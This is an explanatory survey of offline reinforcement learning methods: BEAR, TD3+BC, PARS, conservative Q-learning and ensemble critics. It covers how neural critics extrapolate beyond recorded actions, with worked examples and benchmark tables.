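Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of the complaint in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. If a policy's divergence from the behaviour policy is small, its return can't be much higher, even when the data contain the best behaviour. At a discount of 0.99, though, their bound limits the return only for divergences below about 0.00005, so the ten-action example is the better argument.

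*DexDICE* (2026) compares the two constraints in problems small enough to solve exactly, averaging over 50 random layouts. The distribution constraint passed on the faults of a poor reference policy even when good demonstrations were also available, but the support constraint did not. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* describes InAC, a method that gets the same effect as the support constraint without a separate constraint. InAC trains on recorded actions but weights each one by the inverse of its estimated probability under the behaviour policy, so an action gains no advantage from being common.

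### BEAR

Kumar and colleagues turned the theory into an algorithm called bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR). Its actor maximises the lowest score from several critics, subject to a limit on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the actor's actions and the behaviour policy's.

To compute the MMD, BEAR samples actions x from the actor and actions y from the behaviour policy. A function k gives a similarity of 1 for identical actions and close to 0 for distant ones. Then

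MMD² = average k(x,x′) − 2 · average k(x,y) + average k(y,y′)

The result is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 if both groups sit at the same point, and it approaches 2 if each group is tightly clustered and the two are far apart. The researchers set the limit at 0.05 and let training adjust the constraint's weight.

With enough samples, MMD detects any difference between two distributions, so limiting it would push the actor to match the full distribution of recorded actions. BEAR avoids this by using very few samples. In simulations, the researchers found that a handful of samples can't distinguish a Gaussian distribution from a uniform one over roughly the same range. The estimated MMD was even slightly lower for the uniform one. A low MMD therefore keeps the actor within the range of the recorded actions without forcing it to copy their frequencies. The researchers observed this for simple distributions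 and left a theoretically robust method for many dimensions to future work. In the experiments, four samples worked slightly but consistently better than ten, as this explanation predicts.

Like BCQ, BEAR needs a model of the behaviour policy, because the data rarely contain several actions for the same state. The researchers fitted a Gaussian-based model and sampled the comparison actions from it.

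They tested BEAR on four simulated robots, with a million recorded steps for each from a random, a partly trained or a near-optimal policy:

| Behaviour policy | Ordinary actor-critic (TD3) | BCQ | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Often did well | Poor | Beat the average return in the data |
| Partly trained | Far below BEAR | Close to behaviour cloning | Best by a large margin |
| Near-optimal | Failed | Good | Matched the behaviour policy |

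The unconstrained algorithm's results, in the first column, support the diagnosis as much as BEAR's scores do. The algorithm often worked on random data, which includes every action, but failed on expert data, which omits most of them. If data quality were the problem, it would have done better on the expert data.

The researchers also tried BEAR with a KL constraint instead of MMD. This version did well on some near-optimal data but worse than MMD on average with data from the partly trained policy. On Hopper and Walker2d, its critic's values tended to diverge, and it did worse than MMD even when carefully tuned, but it learned faster on HalfCheetah. BEAR with MMD sometimes deteriorated in long training runs, and the researchers had no rule for when to stop.

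### TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried something much simpler. They took TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower score in its targets, and added an imitation term to the actor's objective. The actor π maximises the average over the data of

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action and λ = 2.5 / (average of |Q(s,a)|). The division is there because actions have a fixed range while values depend on the scale of the rewards. Without it, the balance between the critic and imitation would change from task to task. The only other alteration to TD3 was to rescale each feature of the state to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

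If a state has one recorded action a and Q has a constant slope, the best choice is π(s) = a + (λ/2) · slope. Suppose actions run from −1 to 1 and scores average 100, so λ is 0.025. A slope of 10 moves the action by 0.125, and a slope of 80 moves it by 1, which is half the range. So TD3+BC has no hard boundary, and a critic that rises steeply enough can still pull the actor away from the data.

The imitation term, which is meant to keep the actor near the data, can itself push the actor to an out-of-distribution action. If half the records for a state contain the action −1 and half contain 1, the average squared distance is smallest at 0, an action that nobody took.

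Even so, TD3+BC averaged about 65 on 15 D4RL datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, compared with 40 for behaviour cloning, on a scale where 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is an expert's. It matched Fisher-BRC, a far more complicated method, and trained in 39 minutes, while Fisher-BRC took more than two hours. Changing the constant from 2.5 to 2 or 3 made practically no difference, but scores fell on some tasks when it was 1, which gives imitation more weight, or 4, which gives the critic more influence. Without the imitation term, performance was poor except on some of the datasets collected by a random policy.

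A policy trained offline could have a good average score and still do badly in some episodes. Fujimoto and Gu ran each finished policy for ten episodes and found that the worst episode often scored far below the mean, both for TD3+BC and for the other offline methods. TD3 trained by interaction did not have this problem.

### Too weak, too strict

Mao and colleagues compare these methods with SPOT, a later support-constrained method that estimates how probable each action was under the behaviour policy. Averaging their scores by type of dataset gives:

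| D4RL data | BCQ | BEAR | TD3+BC | SPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 5.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 17.1 |
| Partly trained policy | 59.3 | 31.5 | 63.8 | 76.9 |
| Replay of earlier training | 53.4 | 31.8 | 62.4 | 81.3 |
| Partly trained and expert mixed | 103.3 | 39.6 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Expert | 101.7 | 84.6 | 104.9 | 105.2 |
| AntMaze | 23.8 | 23.7 | 20.0 | 59.9 |

BCQ now scores higher than BEAR on data from a partly trained policy, reversing the 2019 result. This suggests that BEAR's way of enforcing its support constraint is fragile, but it doesn't show that the original results were wrong, because the datasets differ from those of 2019 and the settings may too. The evidence for support constraints in general is better, since SPOT also uses one and has the highest score in five of the six rows.

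TD3+BC is too strict for AntMaze, where a legged robot must reach a goal by combining pieces of different recorded routes, and copying any one of them may not get it there. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave TD3+BC a stronger critic, but it still scored 100 on the simplest maze, about 10 on the medium ones and 2.5 on the large ones. When they let the balance between critic and imitation change during training, the AntMaze average rose from 35.4 to 74.5. ReBRAC, introduced in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), adds newer design choices to TD3+BC. It reached 76.8 in the same comparison, with settings tuned to each dataset. An imitation term can evidently work on these mazes, but one fixed strength doesn't suit every dataset.

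Mao and colleagues' method, ANQ, needs no model of the behaviour policy. It permits any action within a certain distance of a recorded one, and allows more distance around recorded actions that turned out badly. When they gradually loosened the limit, performance rose and then fell, and at the loosest settings the critic's values diverged in some runs. ANQ had the highest totals in their comparison, 1194.5 on the locomotion datasets against 1139.9 for SPOT, but they ran these tests on their own method.

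The older constraints remain in use in 2026. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) criticize policy constraints as too strict to find optimal policies, but they build on TD3+BC and keep a constraint on the actor. They change the actions used in training, shifting them toward ones where two critics agree. *LASER* (2026) keeps actions within the behaviour policy's support with a generative model that imitates that policy. The learner chooses only the model's internal code, which the model turns into an action. The guarantee holds only if the model never turns a permitted code into an action outside the support. BCQ depends on much the same assumption about its generator.

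A constraint that helps a system learn from a fixed dataset can hinder it once it starts to collect new data. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) trained policies offline on six D4RL tasks and then let them learn by interaction. Dropping the constraint when interaction began often caused an immediate fall in performance. Continuing with TD3+BC, which keeps the constraint, avoided the fall, but the policies adapted more slowly and ended up worse. Even when the system had enough offline data to learn an optimal policy, interaction quickly undid what it had learned.

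## What neural networks predict beyond their data: the disc regression and highest-score tests

Kumar and colleagues' recursion describes how an error spreads from state to state, but it doesn't explain the first error. That error depends on what a neural network outputs where it has no data, and those outputs are partly predictable.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Most of the critics described so far are ReLU networks. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of these units computes a function made of straight pieces joined at bends. Training puts bends where they help fit the data. There are few bends beyond the data, so a function that is rising at the edge of the data usually keeps rising.

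In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the slope of a very wide two-layer network's output approaches a constant along any ray from the origin. In their experiments, straight lines fitted the networks' predictions outside the data with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The networks failed to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions beyond the data, but they did extend linear ones when the data covered every direction. The theorem applies to rays through the whole input, which for a critic is the state and action together, so it is only a rough guide to what happens when the state stays fixed and the action changes.

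Suppose the force a on a joint can range from −1 to 1, and its true value is 10 − 10(a − 0.6)². The best force is 0.6, worth 10. If the data stop at 0.4, the critic learns a value of 9.6 there, with a slope of 4. Extending a straight line from that point predicts a value of 12 for a force of 1, although its true value is 8.4. The system then picks full force and does worse than the best recorded action. Straight lines overestimate whenever the true value levels off or falls beyond the data, as it does when pushing harder brings diminishing returns.

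More action dimensions give the score more ways to rise. In a robot with three joints, the force at each joint can increase or decrease, which makes six directions. If the score were equally likely to rise or fall in each direction, independently of the others, it would fall in all six only once in 64 cases.

### Inside and outside the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. If the recorded forces for a single joint are −0.8 and 0.8, the hull runs from −0.8 to 0.8. An unseen force of 0 is inside the hull, with data on both sides, while a force of 1 is outside. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* argues that the serious errors occur outside the hull, where there is no data farther out to stop the critic's estimates from continuing to rise.

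In an earlier paper, *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (2022), Li, Zhan and colleagues trained critics on a simple task in which an agent moves along a line from −10 to 10 in steps of at most 1 and earns more reward the closer it gets to 10. With several differently shaped datasets, the critic's errors were small inside the data's hull and near its boundary, and larger further out. They concluded that deep critics "interpolate well but struggle to extrapolate".

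Their theory, though, is about distance and not strictly about the hull. It bounds the difference between the score of an unseen state-action pair and the score of the nearest recorded pair. If d is the distance between the two pairs and m is the smaller of their distances from the origin, the bound is C(√(m·d) + 2d) for some constant C. An action in the middle of a large gap inside the hull can be further from any record than an action just outside the hull. The bound only compares the two scores, so it doesn't guarantee that either is close to the true value.

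The definition of the hull matters too. The 2025 paper that introduced the PARS algorithm draws the hull around the actions recorded in a single state. With continuous states, there is usually only one such action, so the hull is a single point. Li and colleagues draw it around state-action pairs, so actions recorded in similar states can make up for the lack of data in any one state.

Avoiding every unseen action can make an offline method fail when its data has small gaps. When Li and colleagues removed two small patches of data from the important routes through an AntMaze, three leading methods failed, even though recorded trajectories passed close to the gaps.

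### The highest-score test

The PARS researchers then tested where a critic's highest scores lie. They trained critics on D4RL datasets with targets of the form r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ was the action recorded in the next state, so no unseen action entered the targets. They looked for the highest-scoring action in each state only after training.

They measured the size of each action by its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared components), divided by the largest norm allowed. The table gives averages over five seeds:

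| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-scoring actions | Highest-scoring, with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| pen-cloned (robot hand) | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse (small maze) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| antmaze-ultra-diverse (largest maze) | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Hopper has three joints. An action with full force at one joint and no force at the other two would measure 0.58 on this scale. To reach 0.95 with two joints at full force, the third must be at 84 percent. So the highest-scoring actions are typically close to a corner of the allowed range, where a linear function has its maximum.

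Maximisation is therefore enough to cause the drift toward the edge, without any bootstrapping from unseen actions. The supervised tandem experiment gave similar evidence for Atari, and this test extends it to continuous actions. But the test shows only where the highest scores lie, not how much reward those actions would lose, and full force is sometimes the right choice.

### The disc regression

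Layer normalisation, the change tested in the last column, takes a layer's outputs for each input, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, showed that this limits how high the critic's scores can go. The final score is a weighted sum of normalised features. Since the features have a limited total size, the score cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the size of the weights, however much the action differs from the training data.

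The ceiling is the same for good and bad actions, so it does not rank them correctly. It may also be far from the true values.

To illustrate the effect, Ball and colleagues fitted a network to points inside a disc of radius 0.5, each labelled with its distance from the centre. Without layer normalisation, the predictions outside the disc grew without limit, and with it they stayed bounded. The PARS paper adapted the experiment to test reward scaling, which multiplies every reward by a constant c. The true function was

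y = c · √(x₁² + x₂²)

and the allowed inputs formed a square from −1 to 1 in each direction. The researchers trained a three-layer network on points within the disc, for values of c from 1 to 100.

Without layer normalisation, predictions rose steeply outside the disc at every scale c. With it, they rose less at c = 1 but were still higher than those inside. As c increased, the normalised network's predictions outside the disc fell relative to those inside. When the researchers extended the plot to cover −5 to 5, the outer predictions stayed close to zero compared with the data.

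The true function itself rises outside the disc, from 0.5c at the edge of the data to 1.41c at the corner of the square, although the paper describes the first result as catastrophic overestimation. The function is exactly linear along every ray from the centre, so a network that extended the trend perfectly would be right everywhere. At c = 100, a prediction near zero at the corner would be about 141 too low.

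A system choosing a point in this square would stay within the data and score 0.5c if it used the cautious network, or pick the corner and score 1.41c if it used straight-line extrapolation. If the true function instead rose to 0.5c at the edge of the disc and then fell at the same rate, to −0.41c at the corner, the data inside the disc would be identical. The cautious choice would then be the best one, and the straight line would overestimate the corner by 1.83c.

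No training method can distinguish these two functions using the data alone, so the remedy makes predictions cautious without making them accurate. The PARS paper defines good extrapolation accordingly, requiring only that scores outside the hull stay below the highest score within the data.

### How one update moves other scores

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step at one input changes the network's output at another. For a network f and inputs x and x′, it is

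K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output at x changes with each parameter. A small step that raises the output at x by 1 raises the output at x′ by K(x, x′)/K(x, x).

A straight line f(x) = wx + b shows why a gradient step can change the output more at distant points than at nearby ones. The gradient with respect to (w, b) is (x, 1), so K(0.5, 0.5) = 1.25 and K(0.5, 4) = 3. A gradient step that raises the line by 1 at x = 0.5 therefore raises it by 3/1.25 = 2.4 at x = 4.

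*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) mapped the kernel for a two-layer ReLU network. A small change in the network's output at (0.1, 0.2) changed its output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much, in the same direction. Because a network's outputs usually start near zero, training on positive targets raises the scores of recorded actions, and the scores of distant actions can rise faster. With layer normalisation, the effect was strongest at the trained point and faded with distance.

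This also shows when the cycle that Fakoor and colleagues described, in which rising scores inflate their own targets, makes a critic's values diverge. Take one recorded pair x, and let x* be the next state with the action that the critic scores highest there. Training moves the score of x toward r + γ · f(x*). But the step moves f(x*) as well. If

γ · K(x*, x) > K(x, x)

the target moves away faster than the score approaches it, so the next step is larger. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation. If K(x*, x) were 4.5 times K(x, x), any discount factor above 0.22 would cause divergence.

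With many records, the researchers put these influences into a matrix. Each entry is γ times the influence on a target, minus the influence on a recorded score. Values diverge if and only if the matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, which means that training amplifies some pattern of errors across the data. The theorem assumes that training steps are tiny and that training is late enough for the highest-scoring actions to have settled. It also leaves out the slowly updated copies of the critic that most practical methods use to compute targets.

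Within those limits, the predictions were accurate. Scores passed a million in the runs with a positive largest eigenvalue and in no others. In one run, a line fitted to steps 450 to 500 predicted that the values would become infinite at step 605, and the network collapsed at that step. The highest-scoring actions moved to the border of the allowed range as the values diverged.

Layer normalisation helped most when data were scarce. When Yue and colleagues kept only 1 percent of the records from nine locomotion datasets, adding layer normalisation raised TD3+BC's total score from 70 to 228. It made little difference with the full datasets.

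So layer normalisation can stop scores from growing without limit, but in the highest-score test the normalised critics still preferred actions at the edge.

### Scaling rewards and penalising impossible actions

PARS adds two changes to TD3+BC's critic to deal with this remaining problem.

The method combines layer normalisation with larger rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies every true value by 100, so the best action stays the same, but the network must produce larger differences in output between similar inputs. Without normalisation, it could do this by enlarging its internal features. Normalisation fixes their size, so the network has to distinguish inputs more finely, which makes its features for recorded and unseen actions less similar. Updates that raise the scores of recorded actions then raise the scores of unseen actions less.

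In the disc test, the kernel between a point at the disc's edge and the region outside was high at c = 1 and lower at c = 100. On three AntMaze datasets, the share of inactive units in the critic fell from 91–94 percent to 54–58 percent, which fits the idea that the network was making finer distinctions.

The other change penalises infeasible actions, which the robot could never perform. If forces run from −1 to 1, PARS samples values 100 or 1,000 times those limits and trains the critic to give them the lowest possible return. Scores that kept rising in a straight line would miss this low target, so the penalty discourages rising trends without directly lowering the score of any action the robot can take.

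The penalty may lower scores only slightly within the allowed range. If the score is 50 at a force of 1 and falls in a straight line to 0 at a force of 1,000, it drops by only 0.05 per unit of force. Penalties placed closer to the allowed range did worse in the experiments, probably because they disturbed the scores of feasible actions. The penalty's weight also matters. On one medium AntMaze dataset, the agent's score was 72.5 with a weight of 0.0001, about 92 with weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and 40.5 with a weight of 1.

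### Benchmark results

The PARS paper compares the full method with ten earlier ones on 28 D4RL datasets:

| Tasks | Datasets | TD3+BC | Best earlier average | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 8 | 20.5 | 60.6 | 81.6 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 8 | 64.7 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d | 12 | 58.2 | 76.3 | 77.3 |

PARS's large gain is on AntMaze, especially the two biggest mazes, where it scored 66.4 and 51.4 and no earlier method in the table exceeded 22.4. The researchers tuned PARS for each dataset, but with one setting for all eight mazes, its average was still 78.2.

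On the locomotion tasks, PARS used no imitation term, so only its ensemble of ten critics could keep the policy away from bad actions. The researchers say the ensemble corrects errors on unseen actions inside the hull. Those errors are a reason not to treat the hull as a safe region.

The researchers also added normalisation and reward scaling to implicit Q-learning. Its scores on three mazes rose from 66.5, 45.4 and 13.3 to 83.0, 60.4 and 36.6. Adding the penalty on infeasible actions made almost no further difference. This method's training does not use unseen actions, so the gain must have another source, probably more accurate scores for recorded actions. Some of PARS's own improvement may have the same source.

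### Richer action inputs in online learning

Interaction with the environment normally corrects a critic's inflated scores, but the critic's inputs can make such scores frequent enough to disrupt learning anyway. *For SALE* found this while adding learned representations to TD3. It trains a separate network to predict what follows an action, and gives the critic that network's internal representation of the state and action. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, an action has 8 numbers, while this representation has 256.

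Across ten runs, performance generally improved but sometimes dropped sharply, and the drops coincided with jumps in the critic's value estimates. The researchers found that changing the size of the inputs that depend on the action could make the estimates more or less stable, and that the number of stored records also affected stability. They kept the state description unchanged in these comparisons, so the likely source of the instability was the part of the input that changes with an unseen action. They suggest that adding dimensions to this part makes unseen actions look much more different from recorded ones. The evidence comes from a single environment.

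The remedy was to clip the next-state score in each training target to the range of scores the critic gives to recorded pairs. This stabilised the estimates. Clipping doesn't identify the right action, but during online training it only has to limit the error until the robot tries the action and the result corrects the estimate.

PARS also needed its penalty on infeasible actions during online training. Its AntMaze average rose to 95.2 after 300,000 steps of interaction, but learning became unstable when the researchers removed the penalty at the start of that phase.

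### When extrapolation runs downward

The critic extends a falling trend past the edge of its data just as it extends a rising one. If the true value starts rising again further out, the critic will underrate the actions there. It will also underrate actions beyond the data if the true value rises faster and faster but the critic extends it in a straight line.

The kernel can lower scores as well as raise them. If the targets are negative, training pushes the recorded scores down from zero, and an ordinary ReLU network may push distant scores down even further, which would keep the policy near the data.

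But PARS's protection can do harm when the targets are negative. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so a policy that never reaches its goal has a value of −100. If updates on recorded actions hardly affect the unseen ones, the unseen actions may keep scores near zero and outrank every action in the data. The PARS paper acknowledges that the method works best with positive values, and suggests adjusting the rewards to make the values positive. Adding a constant to each reward is harmless if every episode has the same length, but if an episode can end early, it also rewards the robot for prolonging the episode.

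Methods that restrain the critic can also make it underestimate actions. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, argue that many offline methods score unseen actions too low even inside the hull, where good ones may be available. Their algorithm trains the score of an unseen action toward that of a nearby recorded action, and they report that its value estimates are more accurate than those of TD3+BC. This relies on neighbouring actions having similar true values. If a recorded push is safe but a slightly harder one makes the robot fall, the algorithm will score the harder push too high.

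## Teaching the critic to score unseen actions low: conservative Q-learning

BCQ and BEAR restrict which actions the generator may propose but don't correct the critic's scores for other actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) changes the critic instead. Its method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), trains the critic to give low scores to actions missing from the data, so a generator that follows the scores is less likely to move toward those actions. CQL puts no explicit constraint on the generator.

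### The penalty

CQL adds one term to the usual training loss. It minimises the average, over the recorded pairs (s,a), of

½ · [Q(s,a) − target]² + α · [log Σ exp Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a)]

where the sum runs over all actions a′ possible in s. The squared term is the usual loss, known as the Bellman loss. The logarithm is a soft maximum, a smooth stand-in for the highest score in the state. It is never below the highest score, and it exceeds that score by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The penalty is therefore large when some action scores far above the recorded ones. The coefficient α sets its strength.

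Suppose a state has three actions. Nine in ten records contain action A, one in ten contains B, and none contains C. The critic correctly scores A at 1 and B at 2, but it scores C at 3. The soft maximum is log(e¹ + e² + e³) = 3.41. The average score of the recorded actions is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 2 = 1.1, so the penalty is 2.31α.

For each action, the penalty's push equals the action's share of the sum of exponentials minus its share of the records. A positive result lowers the score and a negative one raises it:

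| Action | Score | Share of the sum | Share of the records | Push from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | up by 0.81α |
| B | 2 | 0.24 | 0.1 | down by 0.14α |
| C | 3 | 0.67 | 0 | down by 0.67α |

C's score falls, as intended. B's score also falls, even though B is the better of the two recorded actions, because the score is high for an action that occurs so rarely.

The Bellman loss pulls A and B back toward their targets, but C has no target. If the critic is a table, C's score keeps falling for ever, though more and more slowly. With the targets fixed at 1 and 2, the other two scores settle as follows:

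| α | Score of A (worth 1) | Score of B (worth 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.24 |

At α = 0.1 the critic still ranks B first. Above 0.225 it ranks A first, so the penalty keeps the learner from choosing C but makes it choose the worse recorded action. The right α also depends on the scale of the rewards. In their robot experiments, Kumar and colleagues adjusted α automatically during training.

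A program can't sum over continuous actions, so it estimates the soft maximum from a sample of them. On a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom, these estimates varied a lot, and a version that weighted actions by the previous policy trained more steadily.

### What the lower bound guarantees

The central theorem concerns a version of CQL that penalises the actions of the policy under evaluation, π. It guarantees that in every state in the data, the average learned score of π's actions is no higher than π's true value. The guarantee holds with high probability under these conditions:

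- The critic can represent every score exactly, as a table can.
- Every possible action appears at least once in the records for each state.
- α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, which shrinks as a state's records accumulate. If the data gave the transition probabilities exactly, any α above zero would do.

The bound applies to an average, so the score of a single action can still be too high, like A's score of 1.20 in the example. Dropping the term that raises the scores of recorded actions gives a bound on each action's score, but the scores are then lower than they need to be. For the soft-maximum version, the proof also requires the policy to change slowly, so the researchers gave the actor a lower learning rate than the critic.

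The condition that every action appears in the records leaves out the actions that the method is mainly for. The formula in the proof shows what happens as an action becomes rare. At each step, the penalty takes off α times the average, over π's actions, of

π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1

If π always takes an action that makes up 90 percent of the records, the formula gives 0.11. For an action that makes up 10 percent it gives 9, and for 1 percent it gives 99. If the 9 recurs at every step, with a discount of 0.99, it adds up to 900. For an action with no records, the formula divides by zero, which corresponds to C's score falling without limit.

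The amount is zero only when π copies the behaviour policy exactly. Kumar and colleagues prove that this version of CQL maximises the return in the environment implied by the data, minus a penalty for departing from the recorded probabilities. It therefore resembles a distribution constraint, a type of constraint that the BEAR paper had criticised a year earlier. In the earlier example with ten equally common actions, where one is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the learner takes the good action every time only if α is at most 0.05. A support constraint allows that choice without such a condition.

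The researchers extended the bound to linear critics and some neural networks, but left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. They therefore measured the gap. The table gives the critic's estimate of the policy's value minus the return that the policy really earned on three Hopper datasets:

| Data | CQL | CQL without the term that raises recorded actions | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
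|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | −7 | −157 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Partly trained and expert | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 66 |

CQL's estimates were modestly too low on all three. Its policies were often good too, which low estimates alone don't guarantee. On Hopper data that mixed random and expert behaviour, CQL scored 110.5 and no other method exceeded 11.1. On the medium AntMaze datasets, it scored 61.2 and 53.7, while the others scored between 0 and 8. The gains were small on data from a single policy. On one robot-hand dataset, the cloned pen task, behaviour cloning beat CQL by 56.9 to 40.3.

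### Subtracting more where the data are thin

CQL is one case of pessimism, the general principle of ranking each action by its estimated value minus a penalty that grows the less the data covers that action. When the values are stored in a table, the penalty can be c/√n, where n is the number of records of the action in that state and c is a constant. The penalty is then 0.1c for an action with 100 records and c for an action with one. An action with no records gets some large fixed penalty.

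In the earlier example of ten worthless unseen actions, at least one outranked the good known action in 82 percent of cases. Suppose we know that the scores for the unseen actions have a standard deviation of 1, and we subtract twice that from each. An unseen action then needs an original score above 3 to outrank the known action, and the chance that any of the ten does so falls to 1.3 percent. But if one of them is really worth 2, twice as much as the known action, its reduced score beats the known action's only 16 percent of the time.

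Programs that can interact with their environment often use the same measure of uncertainty as a bonus rather than a penalty, so that they try unfamiliar actions and learn from the results. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) describes the offline penalty as the counterpart of this bonus.

### The lowest score from many critics

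Counting records is not useful for a neural network on a robot, because almost every state and action is new. An and colleagues measured coverage by how much the scores from several critics differ. They trained N critics with different starting weights and used the lowest score in both the training target and the actor's objective. Training brings the critics' scores together on recorded actions but constrains them less on others, so taking the lowest should reduce the scores of unseen actions more.

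If the critics' scores for an action are like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest of them averages roughly

m − Φ⁻¹((N − π/8)/(N − π/4 + 1)) · σ

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. Two critics subtract about 0.6σ, ten about 1.6σ and 500 about 3.0σ. Because the penalty grows so slowly with N, a strong one is expensive. On HalfCheetah data, An and colleagues confirmed that random actions produced more disagreement than recorded ones and lost more from taking the minimum.

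The method beat CQL on several kinds of task, but on Hopper data from a partly trained policy it needed 500 critics to learn stably. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that, on the same kind of data, the lowest estimate from 20 critics was too high by 885,000.

An and colleagues traced the need for so many critics to the way the critics' scores rise or fall together as an action moves away from the data. Suppose every critic scores a recorded push at 5, and their scores rise by between 3.9 and 4.1 for each extra unit of force. For a push one unit harder, the lowest score is 8.9 and the average is about 9. Taking the minimum instead of the average lowers the score by only 0.1, even if the harder push makes the robot fall. The critics often extrapolate alike, which isn't surprising because they share their data, their architecture and even their training target.

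The paper's proof makes this exact for small departures from a recorded action. Let the critics' slopes have length 1, and let 1 − ε be the lowest cosine similarity between any two of them, where 1 means the same direction. In an action space with d dimensions, there is always some direction in which the variance of the scores at distance k is at most

(1/d) · ((N−1)/N) · k² · ε

With ten critics, three joints and a lowest similarity of 0.97, the standard deviation in that direction is below 0.1k. An actor that moves in that direction is therefore barely penalized, and adding critics helps only if their slopes differ.

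The researchers therefore added a training term that makes the critics' slopes at recorded actions differ more. This cut the number of critics to a tenth while keeping or improving the results. But the critics now disagree near the data partly because they are trained to, so their disagreement is a less direct measure of the uncertainty left by the data and more like a penalty for moving away from a recorded action in any direction.

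### How strong the penalty should be

In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) varied α on Cube Double, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves two cubes to goal positions. They kept the actor's objective fixed, so α could affect the policy only through the critic.

For each α, they measured success and how often the policy chose actions outside the region covered by the data. To estimate that region, they took 32 states from recorded trajectories and sampled 1,000 actions per state from a policy trained by behaviour cloning. They projected these actions onto two dimensions, drew a boundary containing about 95 percent of them, and counted how many of the CQL policy's actions fell outside it.

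As α rose from low values, the share outside fell and success improved. The policy stayed closest to the data at α = 2, where the share outside was lowest, but it completed the task most often at α = 10. Penalties stronger than that lowered success without steadily reducing the share outside any further.

Lin and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty lowers scores broadly and shrinks the differences between them, so the scores no longer distinguish good actions from bad ones. The example with actions A and B shows how the penalty could also put covered actions in the wrong order. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct, and it covers only one task. The researchers also caution that their boundary is not a formal test of which actions are out of distribution. An action can look ordinary in two dimensions and be unusual in the others. Lin and colleagues conclude that the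 generator should only imitate, with an ordinary critic ranking its proposals.

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also find CQL too pessimistic and too sensitive to α, but they keep its penalty and change the training targets. An ordinary target uses one step of the recorded trajectory and then the critic's estimate. Theirs is a weighted average of targets that use one, two, three or more recorded steps before the critic's estimate, with weight (1−λ)λ^(n−1) on the n-step target.

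With λ = 0.7, the targets follow the recording for 3.3 steps on average. At a discount of 0.99, each round of training then passes on at most 96.7 percent of the previous error instead of 99 percent. If each round added a new error of 1, the total could reach about 31, compared with 100 for ordinary targets. Because the targets depend less on the critic's own estimates, a mild penalty can be enough.

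In exchange, the critic learns the value of a mixture that follows the behaviour policy with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise. A large λ therefore brings the critic closer to evaluating the recorded behaviour, which is less useful when that behaviour is poor. Kim and Oh report better results than one-step methods on D4RL and much less sensitivity to α.

### Sparing the good unseen actions

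A uniform penalty also lowers the scores of unseen actions that would have been improvements. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, try to separate these from the harmful ones. Their method, DOSER, proceeds in three steps:

1. It adds noise to an action and asks a diffusion model, trained on the recorded actions, to restore the original. If the restoration error is higher than for most recorded actions, DOSER treats the action as unseen.
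2. A separate model, trained on recorded transitions, predicts the state that the action would lead to. A second diffusion model checks whether that state resembles the data.
3. If it does, DOSER compares the state's estimated value with the value of the state that the best familiar action would lead to. An unseen action that does at least as well counts as beneficial.

Training moves the score of a beneficial unseen action toward a constant times the sum of the best familiar action's score and the difference between the two state values. It moves the score of every other unseen action toward the lowest return possible in the environment. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on D4RL, especially on data from poor policies.

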